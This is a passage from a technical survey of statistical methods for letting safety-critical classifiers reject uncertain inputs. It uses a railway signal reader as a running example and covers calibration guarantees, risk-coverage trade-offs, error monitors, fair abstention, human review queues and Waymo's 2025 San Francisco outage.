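With the Bonferroni correction, a p-value must be at most 0.0125, so no threshold passes and the reader would have to stop at every signal it classifies as proceed. With fixed sequence testing, 0.99 passes because its p-value of 0.018 is below 0.05. The next threshold, 0.97, fails, so the engineers stop testing and use 0.99. Stopping at a failure can miss a good threshold further down the list, so Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points and dividing the 0.05 allowance among them.

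The method can enforce several limits together, such as separate limits on stop signals and caution signals accepted as proceed. It computes a p-value for each limit at each setting and uses the largest. Testing several limits needs no further correction, because a setting passes only if it meets all of them.

The published example of a classifier with a reject option used 5,000 ImageNet photographs to keep the error rate below 15% with 90% confidence, which is an easy target. For a limit of 0.1% at the same confidence, 5,000 accepted cases would be enough to validate one threshold if the classifier got at most one of them wrong.

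### A guarantee on average

Joshi and colleagues use calibration data differently. Their population theorem switches the inputs for which the fallback reduces risk most, but it requires the true probabilities. Algorithm 1 replaces them with estimates and chooses the cutoff on $n$ calibration examples:

1. For each example, compute the estimated reduction in risk from switching to the fallback. For the signal reader, if a violation means reading a stop signal as caution or proceed, this is the estimated probability of stop.
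2. List the candidate cutoffs: zero, every value found in the first step, and one cutoff above all possible values, at which the system never switches.
3. For each cutoff $t$, switch the examples whose value is at least $t$ and leave the others alone. Count the violations, $V(t)$.
4. Compute a slightly pessimistic violation rate:

$$\hat{R}^+(t) = \frac{V(t) + 1}{n + 1}$$

5. Choose the highest cutoff at which this rate is at most the permitted share of violations, $\varepsilon$. If there is none, use a cutoff of zero, so that the system always outputs the fallback.

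Theorem 4.4 covers fallbacks that never cause a violation, whatever the true class. If the calibration examples and the next case come from the same conditions, so that every ordering of them is equally likely, the probability of a violation on the next case, averaged over all possible calibration sets, is at most $\varepsilon$.

To see why, we can imagine adding the next image to the calibration set with its true class, then choosing the highest cutoff at which violations make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n+1$ images. Each image is equally likely to be the new one, so the new image's chance of a violation at that cutoff is at most $\varepsilon$. In reality its true class is unknown, and the formula counts it as a violation at every cutoff, so the real cutoff is never higher than the imagined one. With a completely safe fallback, a lower cutoff can only remove violations, so the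 limit still holds.

The last step fails if the fallback is merely safer than the existing output. Switching can then turn a harmless decision into a violation, so a lower cutoff may be worse for the new case. For this situation, Theorem 4.2 gives a weaker limit for large $n$:

$$\text{average risk} \le \varepsilon + C\, \frac{\ln(n+1)}{n+1}$$

The theorem also needs more assumptions. The fallback's own violation rate must be below $\varepsilon$, and cases with a higher estimated benefit must actually benefit from switching on average, by an amount that does not shrink too fast as the estimate approaches zero. The constant $C$ depends on the unknown data, but the value used in the proof is at least 48. The extra term is then at least 4.4 percentage points with 10,000 calibration cases, and reducing it to 0.1 percentage points takes more than 600,000. The theorem shows that the excess disappears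 as the data grow, but it can't certify a strict safety limit with a calibration set of ordinary size.

The chest X-ray experiment covers both situations. With additional testing as a completely safe fallback, the new policy met its 2% limit, and with a limit of 5% it had nothing to change. Joshi and colleagues used 70% of the images to train a network and 10% each for calibrating the existing system, choosing the cutoff and testing. The table gives averages over 20 random splits for the cases in which no action was completely safe and the limit was 10%:

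| A violation is a cost of at least | Violations before | Violations after | Patients switched | Average cost before | Average cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 10% | 9% | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 19% | 10% | 11% | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 24% | 10% | 16% | 1.23 | 0.61 |

The violation rate was about 10% each time, but the results were rounded to whole percentages, which would hide a small excess. On artificial data with 200 calibration examples and a limit of 18%, the average violation rate was about 17.5% with a completely safe fallback, but it exceeded the limit, at about 18.6%, with a fallback that was safer but not completely safe.

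### The average and the threshold in use

Engineers calibrate once and then use one threshold, perhaps for years, so they can infer little about it from an average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn. Suppose they run Algorithm 1 on 999 images with a limit of 0.1%, using stop as the fallback. The rule allows no violations among the 999, and the average guarantee holds. But if the network alone would violate the limit often enough for the threshold to matter, there is a 37% chance that the chosen threshold's true violation rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%, which is again about $3/n$ for $n = 999$.

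With 9,999 images, the rule allows nine violations. The true rate then has a 46% chance of being above 0.1%, but only a 5% chance of being above 0.16%. More data bring the true rate closer to the 0.1% limit but don't make it much more likely to be below it. Engineers who want 95% confidence in the threshold they install should therefore use a high-probability method, such as Learn then Test. An average guarantee makes more sense for a company that calibrates hundreds of systems separately and cares about their combined error rate.

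The difference is easy to miss in published work because both kinds of result are called guarantees. The guarantee in *LEC* holds on average over the calibration set and the next case, and it concerns selective risk, which can rise or fall as the threshold moves. For selective risk, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* needs an additional argument about how much the threshold changes when one example is removed, so *LEC*'s exact limit is doubtful without a similar argument. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) is more careful, proving only an average guarantee that holds as the calibration set grows. It recommends splitting the data many times to see how often the error rate exceeds the limit.

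### Certifying coverage as well

A reader that always outputs stop never makes a critical error, so a limit on errors alone doesn't show that a system is useful. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, give a guarantee that covers selective risk, coverage and overall benefit together. It holds with high probability for the thresholds actually chosen, and it has four steps:

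1. For each candidate setting, give every accepted error a value of $1 - \alpha$, every accepted correct answer $-\alpha$ and every rejected input 0. The selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the true average of these values is zero or less.
2. Compute an upper bound on that average, and a lower bound on coverage.
3. Keep the settings for which the first bound is at most zero and the second is at least the required coverage, $\pi_{\min}$.
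4. Among these, choose the setting with the highest lower bound on benefit, which counts the value of accepted answers minus the cost of rejections. If there are none, return "infeasible".

For $m$ settings, the guarantee requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{32 \ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}}$$

examples. With 35 settings and an allowance of 5%, that is about 640 examples if coverage must be at least 50%, and about 32,000 if 1% is enough. Satisfying this condition doesn't ensure that any setting will pass.

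On artificial data, 150 of 480 runs produced a certified setting, and none of those broke its limits. By the formula for zero errors, this puts the true failure rate below 2%. Half of the 16 configurations never produced a certified setting. The tests on real images used error limits of 5% and 10%.

The method needs a lot of test data when the limit on right-or-wrong errors is strict. With 35 settings and a limit of 0.1%, its formula for selective risk requires about 25,000 accepted cases without an error, while the Clopper–Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction requires 6,548. Yu and Liu designed their bound to also handle graded losses, such as the share of wrongly labelled pixels in an image. They acknowledge that simpler bounds can be tighter when only the error rate matters. Engineers could instead combine two Clopper–Pearson bounds, one on errors and one on coverage, and divide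 the allowance between them.

### Safety integrity levels

Industrial standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list two sets of limits, one per use for parts that work only occasionally and one per hour for parts in continuous operation. The table adds how much failure-free testing would show each limit with 95% confidence:

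| Level | Failures per use | Failure-free uses needed | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million |

The limits per hour apply to the signal reader because it works all the time the train is running. The limits per use are for equipment such as an emergency valve that may sit idle for years, so testing the reader on 2,995 stop signals would not support a claim of level 3. That claim would take 30 million hours of testing, or about 3,400 years for one train. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, give the same hourly ranges for railways in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They say that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy,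 which falls far short, and that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it.

To convert an error rate into failures per hour, engineers need to know how often the reader faces situations where an error is dangerous. Suppose a train meets two stop signals an hour, and the reader accepts 0.01% of stop signals as something less cautious. That makes $2 \times 10^{-4}$ critical errors per hour, 2,000 times the limit for level 3. If a separate system brakes the train after 99.9% of these errors, the dangerous failure rate drops to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, still twice the limit. To meet the limit without such a system, the reader could misread only one stop signal in 20 million, and showing this would take about 60 million stop signals read without error.

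An error rate per image is even harder to convert. If the camera takes 200 images as the train approaches each signal, a rate of 0.01% per image could mean that the reader misreads one signal in 10,000 throughout the approach, or that it misreads one signal in 50 for a single image and corrects itself in the next. The second kind of error might be harmless if the train responds only to several matching images in a row, but the first would let the train pass a red light. Multiplying the rate by the number of images per hour gives the same result in both cases.

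Repeated images also make a test set look larger than it is. A set of 30,000 images might come from only 150 approaches, and images from the same approach share their light, weather and dirt on the lens. In the worst case, the set counts as only 150 independent samples, and a test with no errors then gives an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 0.01%.

The bounds also assume that the test cases are a random sample of those the signal reader will encounter. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* states the same condition for its guarantee. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets almost never satisfy it, because people collect pictures that are easy to find or that fill a quota for each class. Collecting more pictures in the same way doesn't help. They conclude that held-out test sets have little statistical basis and that researchers should instead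 examine how a model reaches its decisions. That conclusion is too strong for a signal reader. They describe an exception, a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. A railway could likewise record every signal that a fleet passes in a year, and the bounds would then apply to those lines for as long as conditions stayed the same.

For obstacle detection on freight trains, with a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour, Gleirscher and colleagues rejected plain random sampling because confirming very small error rates takes too many samples. They propose dividing obstacle images into groups that the network treats as equivalent, then drawing random images until every group has appeared at least once. If many images fit no group, the engineers retrain the network and start again. This checks that the test covers everything the network has learned to recognise, but the dangerous obstacles are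 those outside every group. Without further assumptions, even if 10,000 random obstacles all fit a group, 0.03% of obstacles could still fit none. They also conclude that a single neural-network channel can't reach level 3, so their design depends on six channels failing independently.

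## The trade-off between errors and unresolved cases

A stricter threshold prevents some errors but leaves more inputs unresolved. A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. To plot it, engineers accept the test images one at a time, in descending order of certainty score, and record the selective risk after each.

The tests in *ShiftGuard* supply the numbers for such a curve. The network misclassifies 708 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. With entropy as the certainty score, five points on the curve are as follows. The last three columns compare each row with the row above it:

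| Images accepted | Errors | Selective risk | Errors avoided | Correct answers given up | Given up per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% | – | – | – |
| 9,000 | 281 | 3.12% | 427 | 573 | 1.3 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% | 183 | 817 | 4.5 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% | 55 | 945 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 35 | 1,965 | 56 |

Rejecting the 1,000 least certain images removes 60% of the errors and loses 1.3 correct answers for each error removed. This ratio rises to 56 as the number of accepted images falls from 7,000 to 5,000. The increase can't be seen in the average over all 5,000 rejections, which remove 700 errors and lose 4,300 correct answers, or about six per error. Rejecting the remaining images as well would remove the last eight errors, but lose 624 correct answers for each.

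### How other scores did

*ShiftGuard* compares entropy with the top softmax value and with a distance score. The distance is measured between the network's internal values for an image and their average for the predicted class. It also tests two combinations, each of which uses a small statistical model to predict errors from several scores. The table gives the number of errors among the accepted images:

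| Score | 5,000 accepted | 7,000 accepted | 8,000 accepted | 9,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 |
| Top softmax value | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy and top softmax value | 8 | 43 | 99 | 282 |
| Distance | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| All three | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |

Adding the distance score to the other two quadrupled the errors at 50% coverage but made almost no difference at 90%. The paper suggests an untested explanation. Most images have very high and nearly equal certainty, and the tiny differences still help to find the errors. A noisy distance score may change how those images are ranked.

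The worse ranking also raised the unresolved rate. With a 5% error limit and 500 calibration images, the system could accept 80.6% of the test images using entropy but only 67.7% using all three scores. With 1,000 calibration images, the gap shrank from 13 to 4 percentage points. These results come from one network trained once on one dataset, so the tiny differences between the first three rows are not meaningful. Better distance scores exist, and this result is not evidence against them.

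### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often report the selective risk at one fixed coverage. This is easy to understand, but the result depends on the coverage they pick. At 90% coverage, entropy and the combination of all three scores make nearly the same number of errors (281 and 286), but at 50%, one makes 8 and the other 34.

The AURC avoids this choice by averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* argues that the AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high certainty. These errors count even at low coverage, where selective risk is calculated from few images and each error raises it more. In a test of 10,000 images, an error on the most certain image adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one on the image in the middle of the ranking.

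In a set of ten predictions with two errors, for example, a score that ranks the errors first and last has an AURC of 0.30, while one that ranks them fifth and sixth has an AURC of 0.15. Yet both scores put an error above a correct prediction in 8 of the 16 possible pairs, so they rank equally well by that measure.

The paper's alternative, the AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by accepted inputs. This is the remaining error rate that Henne and colleagues used, averaged over all levels of coverage. In the example, it is 0.11 for both scores. For a large test set in which every error counts the same, it equals

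$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A)\, a\, (1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the accuracy without rejections and $A$ is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher certainty score than a random wrong one. A higher accuracy or a better ranking always lowers the AUGRC, which is not true of the AURC. For the *ShiftGuard* network, the formula gives 0.0076 with entropy and 0.0103 with all three scores, a difference of 36%. The AURC puts the difference at 58%, because many of the extra errors have high certainty.

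The choice of measure affects which methods look best. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 certainty scores on five of six datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the other method had made a few errors with very high certainty. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

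That is a good argument for the AUGRC in comparisons between methods, especially if the labels contain mistakes. For a signal reader, though, misreading a red light as "proceed" is worse when the classifier is nearly certain, because a threshold can catch only the doubtful misreadings. Engineers installing a single threshold don't need either area, because both include thresholds nobody would use. The paper also recommends selective risk at the chosen threshold for judging a particular application.

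### Finding the cheapest point

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, choose a point on the curve by minimising the expected cost per decision:

$$J(\tau) = C_{\text{err}} \cdot \text{Risk}(\tau) \cdot \text{Cov}(\tau) + C_{\text{def}} \cdot (1 - \text{Cov}(\tau))$$

Here $\text{Risk}$ is the selective risk, $\text{Cov}$ is the coverage, $C_{\text{err}}$ is the penalty for an error and $C_{\text{def}}$ is the penalty for using the fallback. The robot acts if its uncertainty is at most $\tau$, so a lower $\tau$ is stricter. Gaus and colleagues varied the penalty for an error from 0.5 to 20 times the penalty for a fallback. At low ratios, the best $\tau$ was 1.0, which accepts every prediction. At a ratio of 20, it was 0.236, and the robot often used the fallback.

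The same formula works for the *ShiftGuard* counts. With a cost of 1 for each rejection, the total costs for 10,000 images are:

| Cost of an error | Accept all | Accept 9,000 | Accept 8,000 | Accept 7,000 | Accept 5,000 | Accept none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,416 | 1,562 | 2,196 | 3,086 | 5,016 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3,540 | 2,405 | 2,490 | 3,215 | 5,040 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 14,160 | 6,620 | 3,960 | 3,860 | 5,160 | 10,000 |
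| 1,000 | 708,000 | 282,000 | 100,000 | 46,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 |

The option with the lowest total penalty moves to the right as the penalty for each error rises. At 1,000, the signal reader's penalty for classifying a stop signal as proceed, accepting nothing gives the lowest total. A threshold that accepts fewer than 5,000 images might still do better if hardly any of the eight remaining errors are among the images the network is most certain about. Otherwise, no threshold makes this network worth using at that penalty, and the engineers need a better one.

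Gaus and colleagues reached a similar limit with a much weaker classifier, which recognised seven kinds of activity in EGO4D, a set of first-person videos. Acting on only the most certain 10% of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. If an error is 20 times as bad as a fallback, the formula gives this policy an average loss of 1.30 per decision, compared with 1 for always falling back.

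For this classifier, the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of certainty score. Replacing entropy with the margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simulation, Gaus and colleagues mapped the activity labels to three robot movements (left, straight on and right), and a wrong movement could cause a collision. As the robot acted on a larger share of its predictions, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35%. When they made the robot act equally often with each of four certainty scores, the collision rates were almost the same.

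Certainty scores are also useful only when the network is reasonably accurate. Gaus and colleagues trained the same design on different amounts of data to find the accuracy at which its uncertainty began to rank errors consistently. It was about 33%, 58% and 70% on three datasets, so the minimum accuracy depends on the dataset.

The formula assumes that every fallback has the same cost and never fails. When the simulated robot drove straight on instead of waiting safely, costs and collisions rose substantially. The formula should include at least one more term for a fallback that can cause an accident.

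### Separate counts for a fallback class

When a classifier has a fallback class, the direction of an error also matters. The *ShiftGuard* network classified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. If "dog" were the more cautious class, the first 67 errors would be critical and the other 66 would be needlessly cautious, but the risk–coverage curve weights them all equally.

Engineers should therefore plot critical errors and needless caution separately. For the signal reader's 1,000 test images, the counts might be as follows. The first two rows use the earlier invented test, the third adds an invented stricter threshold, and in the last row the reader always outputs stop:

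| Images accepted | Critical errors | Needless caution | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 26 | 4.5% |
| 900 | 5 | 83 | 1.7% |
| 800 | 2 | 156 | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 700 | – |

Reducing the number of accepted images from 1,000 to 900 adds about four cases of needless caution for each critical error avoided, and reducing it further to 800 adds 24 for each. Selective risk falls only slightly in the second step, from 1.7% to 1.3%, although critical errors fall by more than half.

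The unresolved rate isn't a good measure of delay either. Of the 100 unresolved images at the looser threshold, 27 showed a stop signal, so the train had to brake anyway. A high unresolved rate could cause little delay on a line with many stop signals, but where nearly every signal shows proceed, almost every unresolved case is a needless stop.

### Fail-controlled classifiers

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, treat the trade-off as a question of software design. A fail-controlled classifier can be right, be wrong or withhold its answer, and ideally it withholds only the wrong answers. They describe nine designs, most of them adapted from older safety-critical software:

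- A self-checking classifier uses its own measure of certainty.
- A watchdog timer rejects answers that take unusually little or much time to compute.
- An input check looks for strange data, an output check looks at the class probabilities, and a safety wrapper can do both.
- Recovery blocks try one classifier after another until one is certain enough.
- Voting, weighted voting and stacking combine several classifiers. In stacking, another classifier learns how to combine their answers.

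To measure the price of rejections, Khokhar and colleagues use the share of rejected answers that were really wrong. If that share is $q$, the system gives up $(1-q)/q$ correct answers for each error avoided. They tested the input check, the output check and the safety wrapper on tables of data about computer networks, a metro control system and software errors. To imitate surprises, they left some kinds of attack or failure out of the training data. These are some of the results:

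| Task and classifier | Design | Errors before | Errors after | Rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | Safety wrapper | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Network attacks, naive Bayes | Input check | 26.9% | 25.3% | 22.2% | 7% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | Output check | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 37% |
| Network attacks, decision tree | Output check | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0% | – |
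| Metro failures, random forest | Input check | 12.6% | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.6% |

In the top row, the system lost about 1.3 correct answers for each error it avoided, similar to the first step of the *ShiftGuard* curve. The same kind of input check was useless for naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. Rejecting cases at random would have caught nearly four times as many of its errors, because an input check rejects the same cases whichever classifier it is used with, and naive Bayes made most of its mistakes on other cases.

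Both output checks used a threshold of 0.8. The decision tree always gave its answer a probability of 1, so none of its answers fell below the threshold, while 62% of logistic regression's answers did. A threshold copied from one classifier to another is therefore close to arbitrary.

The metro result is nearly perfect, but the test may have been easy. Oil leaks were missing from the classifier's training data, and such unfamiliar cases made up 12% of the test set, almost exactly the error rate, so the input check probably caught one distinctive kind of failure. The results on photographs were weaker. For flowers, only 30% to 40% of the answers that the output checks and safety wrappers rejected were wrong.

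Stacking was the only design that increased the number of correct answers. With two classes, normal and abnormal, the combining classifier could learn from the data that rejected cases were usually abnormal and use "abnormal" as the fallback class. This makes sense if abnormal cases are common among the rejections, but it selects the most likely class rather than the safest one.

### A benchmark of safety monitors

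In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) tested whether one monitor could learn to recognise the mistakes of many classifiers. Their system, SPROUT, does not need access to a classifier's internal workings. It computes up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure, such as entropy, agreement with other classifiers and how well a separate network can reconstruct the input. Another classifier then uses these measures to decide whether to reject the monitored classifier's answer.

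The benchmark has 31 tabular datasets and 4 image datasets. For ordinary tabular classifiers, Khokhar and colleagues trained the monitor on 26 datasets and tested it on the other five, and repeated this with five splits. One training set combined 234 experiments and had more than 13 million examples. For images, they trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. The monitor therefore had to identify mistakes on tasks it was not trained on, although some of its measures still needed training data from the new task.

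On one set of network attacks, logistic regression was wrong 22.63% of the time. The monitor eliminated these errors by rejecting 22.64% of the answers, so almost every rejected answer was wrong. On food photographs, the monitor cut the error rate of AlexNet, an older image network, from 16.7% to 3.3%. It helped only a little on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. It was also less effective for classifiers trained without labels, though it still at least halved their errors.

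Agreement with other classifiers was the most useful kind of measure. This makes the logistic regression result less surprising, because the monitor could compare that model with stronger classifiers. Engineers with a stronger classifier could use it instead. The comparison also used classifiers that never reject anything, so it doesn't show how much better the monitor is than a threshold on the top softmax value. *ShiftGuard* gives some reason to check this, since its extra measure made the ranking worse.

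The monitor took four to five times as long as the classifier alone. A slower answer leaves a train approaching a signal less distance to brake, so the delay adds a safety risk that an error rate doesn't include.

### Flagging uncertain brain scans

A medical example from 2023 achieved a much lower unresolved rate. Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification*, worked with DAT-SPECT, a scan that shows the loss of dopamine-related nerve endings in diseases such as Parkinson's. Five networks vote on whether a scan is normal or reduced. Two further groups of five networks decide whether that answer is uncertain:

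1. Train one group to miss as few reduced scans as possible. Its training examples contain 11 reduced scans for every normal one, missed reductions carry a higher penalty, and two votes out of five are enough for "reduced".
2. Train the other group in the opposite way, so that it rarely calls a normal scan reduced.
3. Flag the scan for a doctor if the two groups disagree.

Even the group that tends to label scans "reduced" labels a clearly normal scan "normal", so disagreement should indicate a borderline case. Doctors' readings support this. The system flagged 15 of the 38 scans on which repeated readings had differed, but only 6 of the 452 on which all readings agreed.

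In the main test of 490 scans, the voting networks made ten errors. The system flagged 21 scans (4.3%), of which nine were errors and 12 were correct answers, again a ratio of 1.3 correct answers per error avoided. Accuracy on the remaining scans was 99.8%. Three other methods, set to flag the same number of scans, caught only 40% to 80% of the errors.

The results were worse on 640 scans from the same hospital but a different type of camera. The voting networks made 38 errors, 37 of which were missed reductions, and the system flagged only 20 of the 38. It also flagged a slightly smaller share of scans, 3.9% instead of 4.3%, even though the error rate had almost tripled, so monitoring the unresolved rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

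On 645 scans from an outside research project, the system caught 12 of 13 errors while flagging 6.5% of scans. So a change of equipment doesn't always cause trouble, but labelled scans from the new camera would have revealed the problem before doctors relied on the system.

### Who gets the unresolved cases

An overall unresolved rate can hide a high rate for a rare class, just as an overall error rate can. Suppose 100 of 10,000 signal images show a rare design. If the reader leaves 5% of the ordinary signals and 60% of the rare ones unresolved, the overall rate is only 5.55%. If most of the rare signals are on one branch line, trains there will stop at more than half of them.

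Recognition rates can differ widely even between common classes. The *ShiftGuard* network recognised 97.1% of the cars but only 83.7% of the cats. Unresolved rates can differ just as much, as they did between species in Justen and colleagues' tick classifier.

A group can also lose out through accepted errors. In this invented test, the reader is weaker on an older signal design, and its certainty scores are less reliable there:

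| | Common design | Older design |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 900 | 100 |
| Errors without a threshold | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Unresolved | 100 (11%) | 30 (30%) |
| Errors among accepted images | 5 of 800 (0.6%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |

The error rate among accepted images falls from 6.5% to 2.4% overall, but it rises from 20% to 23% for the older signal design, because the classifier would have misclassified only 4 of the 30 images it left unresolved for that design. Trains on lines with old signals therefore stop more often with little gain in safety. If the fallback is stop, critical errors on these lines do not increase.

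Removing flagged cases can narrow the gap between two error rates in percentage points but widen it as a ratio. In the brain-scan study, the error rate was 2.0% in the main test and 5.9% with the other camera. Removing flagged scans lowered the rates to 0.2% and 2.9%. The difference shrank from 3.9 to 2.7 percentage points, but the ratio grew from about 3 to about 14.

Jones and colleagues showed in 2021 that abstaining can harm some demographic groups even if it improves overall accuracy, according to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025). The gap between groups widens when abstaining removes errors mainly for the majority.

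Lenders and colleagues propose a method, IFAC, that can reject a prediction because it looks unfair as well as because it is uncertain. It handles decisions with two outcomes, such as predicting a high or low income, and checks each prediction in three steps:

1. Check whether the person belongs to a subgroup that the classifier seems to treat differently. To find such subgroups, the method compares how often the classifier gives an outcome $Y$ to people with legitimate features $L$ and sensitive features $S$, and to people with the same $L$ but not $S$:

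$$\text{slift} = P(Y \mid L, S) - P(Y \mid L, \text{not } S)$$

2. If the person belongs to such a subgroup, find similar people inside and outside a reference group that the engineers assume receives favourable treatment, such as white men. If the two sets have very different rates of favourable outcomes, mark the prediction as unfair.
3. Compare the certainty score with a threshold. Fair and unfair predictions have separate thresholds.

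For example, suppose the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and for 40% of other people with one. The difference of 0.50 marks the subgroup as at risk. The method then acts as follows:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Keep the prediction | Send to a person |
| Unfair | Send to a person | Switch to the other outcome |

Lenders and colleagues report that this reduces differences between groups in error rates and favourable decisions. The reviewer also sees the rule and the comparisons behind each unfairness rejection, which could help them decide whether the concern is justified.

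The improvement applies to the predictions the system keeps. People in the flagged subgroups may still wait for human review more often than others, so engineers should also report unresolved rates for each group. The method also needs data on race, sex or other sensitive features, and someone has to choose the reference group. The check in the second step compares people with past outcomes, which may be unfair.

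Switching uncertain predictions is hard to justify in a safety-critical system. Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. But if a medical classifier were unsure about a "diseased" diagnosis, switching it would label the patient "healthy" and send them home, which is the opposite of a safe fallback. A safer version would assign every rejected prediction to the fallback class and treat frequent fallbacks in one group as a reason to collect more training data for that group.

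## Handling the unresolved cases

If low sun leaves a train's signal classifier uncertain about a green light, it outputs "stop", and the system then needs a way to get the train moving again. The system can hold the brakes and read the signal again, then pass the case to a second model or a person if that fails. Any of these steps could release the train at a red light, so each needs its own limit on errors.

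### Holding the stop and looking again

The stop should last until a later reading or a person releases it. If it expired after a set time, the train would move off without anyone knowing what the signal showed. Engineers should also require a higher score to release the brakes than to accept an ordinary prediction. Otherwise, a score that hovers around the threshold could make the output alternate between stop and proceed.

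When the classifier can't read a railway signal, new images help most while the train is still moving. From half the distance, the signal covers four times as many pixels, and the sun may no longer be right behind it. If the train starts braking early enough to stop before the signal, the classifier can keep checking new images, and the train can release its brakes if a clearer one shows that it may proceed. Once the train has stopped, the camera records almost the same picture each time.

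Repeated frames of the same scene are not independent evidence. On the line with only stop and proceed signals, the reader accepts proceed only at odds of at least 1,000 to 1. If one frame gives odds of 10 to 1, three independent readings would multiply to 1,000 to 1. But if a smear on the lens makes a red light look green, it does so in all three frames, and the odds remain about 10 to 1.

It is also dangerous to keep looking until one frame passes. Suppose each frame of a stop signal has a 0.1% chance of passing as proceed because of random camera noise. Over 200 frames, the chance that at least one passes is

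$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

The reader should therefore release the brakes only when several frames agree. Engineers should choose that rule using recordings of whole approaches and count each approach as one case, which accounts for both problems.

### Asking a second model

A second model can't recover information that the camera didn't capture. This missing information causes what Rabanser and Papernot call Bayes noise. If the sun has washed out the lamp's colour, the system needs another camera or a different exposure. If the lamp is visible but the network is too small to recognise an unusual signal, a larger network may succeed.

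The second model needs its own threshold, chosen on the images that the first one left unresolved. To show with 95% confidence that the second model releases the train at no more than 0.1% of unresolved stop signals, engineers must test it on 2,995 of them without an error. In the invented test, only 27 of 1,000 images were unresolved stop signals, so the engineers would have to label about 111,000 images to find that many.

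### Asking a person

The remaining cases go to a person, whose time is limited. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, leaves 4% unresolved and each takes 3 minutes to review, the work adds up to

$$10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 3 = 1{,}200 \text{ minutes} = 20 \text{ hours a day}$$

If bad weather raises the unresolved rate to 20%, the same system needs 100 hours of review a day.

Even 20 hours of work is too much for one reviewer on duty around the clock, because cases arrive at irregular times. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* treats review as a standard queue and gives the condition for keeping it under control:

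$$\frac{\lambda r}{k \mu} < 1$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of decisions per hour, $r$ the unresolved rate, $k$ the number of reviewers and $\mu$ the number of cases each can finish per hour. With one reviewer and a 4% unresolved rate, the ratio is 0.83. The queue is stable, but by the usual formula cases wait an average of 15 minutes for review. A second reviewer cuts this to about 40 seconds.

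At an unresolved rate of 20%, about 83 cases arrive each hour and the system needs five reviewers. If only two are on duty, they can finish 40 an hour. After three hours, 130 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait more than three hours.

The paper suggests allowing more errors when reviewers are overloaded, so that the system refers fewer cases to them. This is risky for a network that reads railway signals, because the conditions that cause a surge in referrals, such as fog, often also cause the network to make more mistakes. Running fewer trains would be a safer way to reduce the reviewers' workload.

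### The San Francisco power outage

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

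According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines it. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure the backlog alone.

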